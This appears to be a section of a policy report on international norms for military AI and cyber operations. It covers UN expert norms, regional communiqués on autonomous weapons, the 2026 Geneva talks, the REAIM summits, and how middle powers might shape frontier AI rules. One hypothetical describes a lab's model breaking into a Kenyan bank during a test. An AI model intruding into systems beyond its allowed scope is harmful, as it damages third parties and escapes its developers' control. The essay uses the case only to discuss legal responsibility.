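Individual attacks are evidence against the norms' effectiveness, but they don't show how many attacks there would have been without the norms. In December 2015, five months after the UN experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, and Russia was one of the 20 governments in the expert group. In July 2025 Singapore announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. Singapore did not name a state, but security researchers link the group to China, which denies involvement.

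Governments on both sides of the UN debate over a new treaty have doubted that the existing norms are working. Canada, Germany and the United States opposed a treaty and argued that the problem was poor compliance with the norms. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua argued that voluntary norms can't keep the peace. Both arguments imply that some states ignore the norms.

ASEAN has no agreed way to decide that a state has violated a norm. APLN recommends that willing members pool their technical investigators, starting with criminal groups because accusing them is less risky than accusing a government. The African Union's position sets no penalty for violations. Its drafter acknowledges that African states found it easier to agree because they are neither the main targets of hostile cyber operations nor the leading attackers. The same governments would also find it easier to agree on a frontier AI text,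 since none of them would have to restrain a frontier developer at home, but the text would not bind the states where those developers are based.

### From the regional communiqués to Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty on such weapons in a communiqué at Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration that September, and West African states followed with a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. In all three texts, which are themselves soft law, the governments call for binding law. These groupings were smaller than the Organization of American States and the African Union, although nearly all the governments involved belong to one of the two.

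The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Its preamble acknowledges the conference in Costa Rica and the CARICOM conference in Trinidad and Tobago. A second resolution a year later received 166 votes and set up consultations in New York open to every UN member. The open consultations mattered to the regional groups because the main talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and which many African and Caribbean states have not joined.

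The demand predates the communiqués. A group of states including Costa Rica, the Philippines, Nigeria and Sierra Leone proposed a new protocol to the convention in 2022. A year earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended that states prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, and the Belén text uses much the same formula. The regional meetings probably widened support for a position that a few active governments already held.

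The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. More than 100 states wanted new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that seven states, including three from Latin America (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), led the push to finish a binding treaty within a year. A more popular proposal gave negotiators until 2028.

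The conference works by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. The majority gave up its call for a "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

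Governments therefore agreed to begin developing international rules but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, considers the outcome empty because Russia or the United States can veto any later move to binding rules. A more generous reading is that states now have a shared task and a date, which they had failed to agree on in more than a decade of discussion.

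The communiqués probably helped produce the large majority that wanted negotiations, and pressure from that majority may explain why the conference reached any agreement. The communiqués had no visible effect on Russia. The wording dropped in the last hours was close to the Belén communiqué's central demand, so the regional groups influenced the opening proposals more than the final text.

### The REAIM summits

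In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea, both middle powers, began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), at which governments endorse nonbinding principles on matters such as legal compliance and human involvement. The endorsement totals below come from Ariga's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026).

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
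| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The later texts were more detailed, which may explain some of the losses. Ariga emphasises each state's fear that accepting limits will put it behind its competitors. Some governments also hesitate to endorse principles that might later conflict with the wishes of Washington or Beijing. American policy also changed. A 2026 Pentagon strategy directs the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

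An endorsement in 2023 evidently did not commit either power to the process for long. The summits have had more success at the UN, where the two founding hosts sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, and most states voted for it. As with autonomous weapons, middle powers could put a subject on the UN's agenda but could not keep the leading military powers involved.

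### Norms for states and rules for companies

Cyber norms and military AI principles are addressed to states, but guidance on frontier AI has to change what companies do. Even the UN norm on technology supply chains calls on states, not manufacturers, to take reasonable steps to ensure that products are secure. Companies can't vote in the General Assembly, and the kind of customary law the African Union hopes to influence would generally not bind them.

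If a Californian laboratory's model broke into a Kenyan bank during a test, then under the African Union's position the intrusion would violate Kenya's sovereignty only if the US government was responsible. But the United States would have a duty to take feasible measures to stop it once it knew, or should have known, about the intrusion. Kenya's complaint would be against the US government, which would then have to decide whether to act against the laboratory. Such international law affects a developer only through its home government, so it depends on the United States and China, the two governments that middle powers find hardest to influence.

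Companies may be easier to influence than states in one respect, because they have customers and sign contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to remove safeguards from its models. The US government banned the company's products, but according to Ariga the armed forces kept using Claude in targeting operations in Iran. Ariga concludes that militaries depend heavily on a few private developers, and recommends that American allies agree on shared requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting. If allies made these requirements a condition of military purchases and joint projects, as with the joint procurement discussed earlier, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, which attacking states do not have under cyber norms.

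### Votes and wording for a wider negotiation

Regional agreements can supply votes and ready-made wording for wider negotiations. The members of ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS, excluding the United States, make up about half of the UN's 193 members. If they agreed on a text about frontier AI, they could probably pass a General Assembly resolution over American and Chinese objections, because the Assembly votes by majority. The resolution would not be binding, but it could start negotiations that would not have to proceed by consensus.

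After consensus talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only limited rules on landmines in 1996, Canada led separate negotiations on a treaty that banned them the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China, where nearly all the developers are based, would be even less useful unless its members also used their markets or purchases as leverage.

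UN members considered proposals for new cyber norms, including some on AI, but reached consensus on none. They did adopt a contact directory, a modest procedure that several regions had already tried. A similar directory for AI incidents could list a responsible official in each government and a contact at each frontier developer, and regular test messages could check that both respond. If Singapore and a few neighbours ran one for a year, they could add a tested procedure to Singapore's September 2026 proposal for common UN rules on AI.
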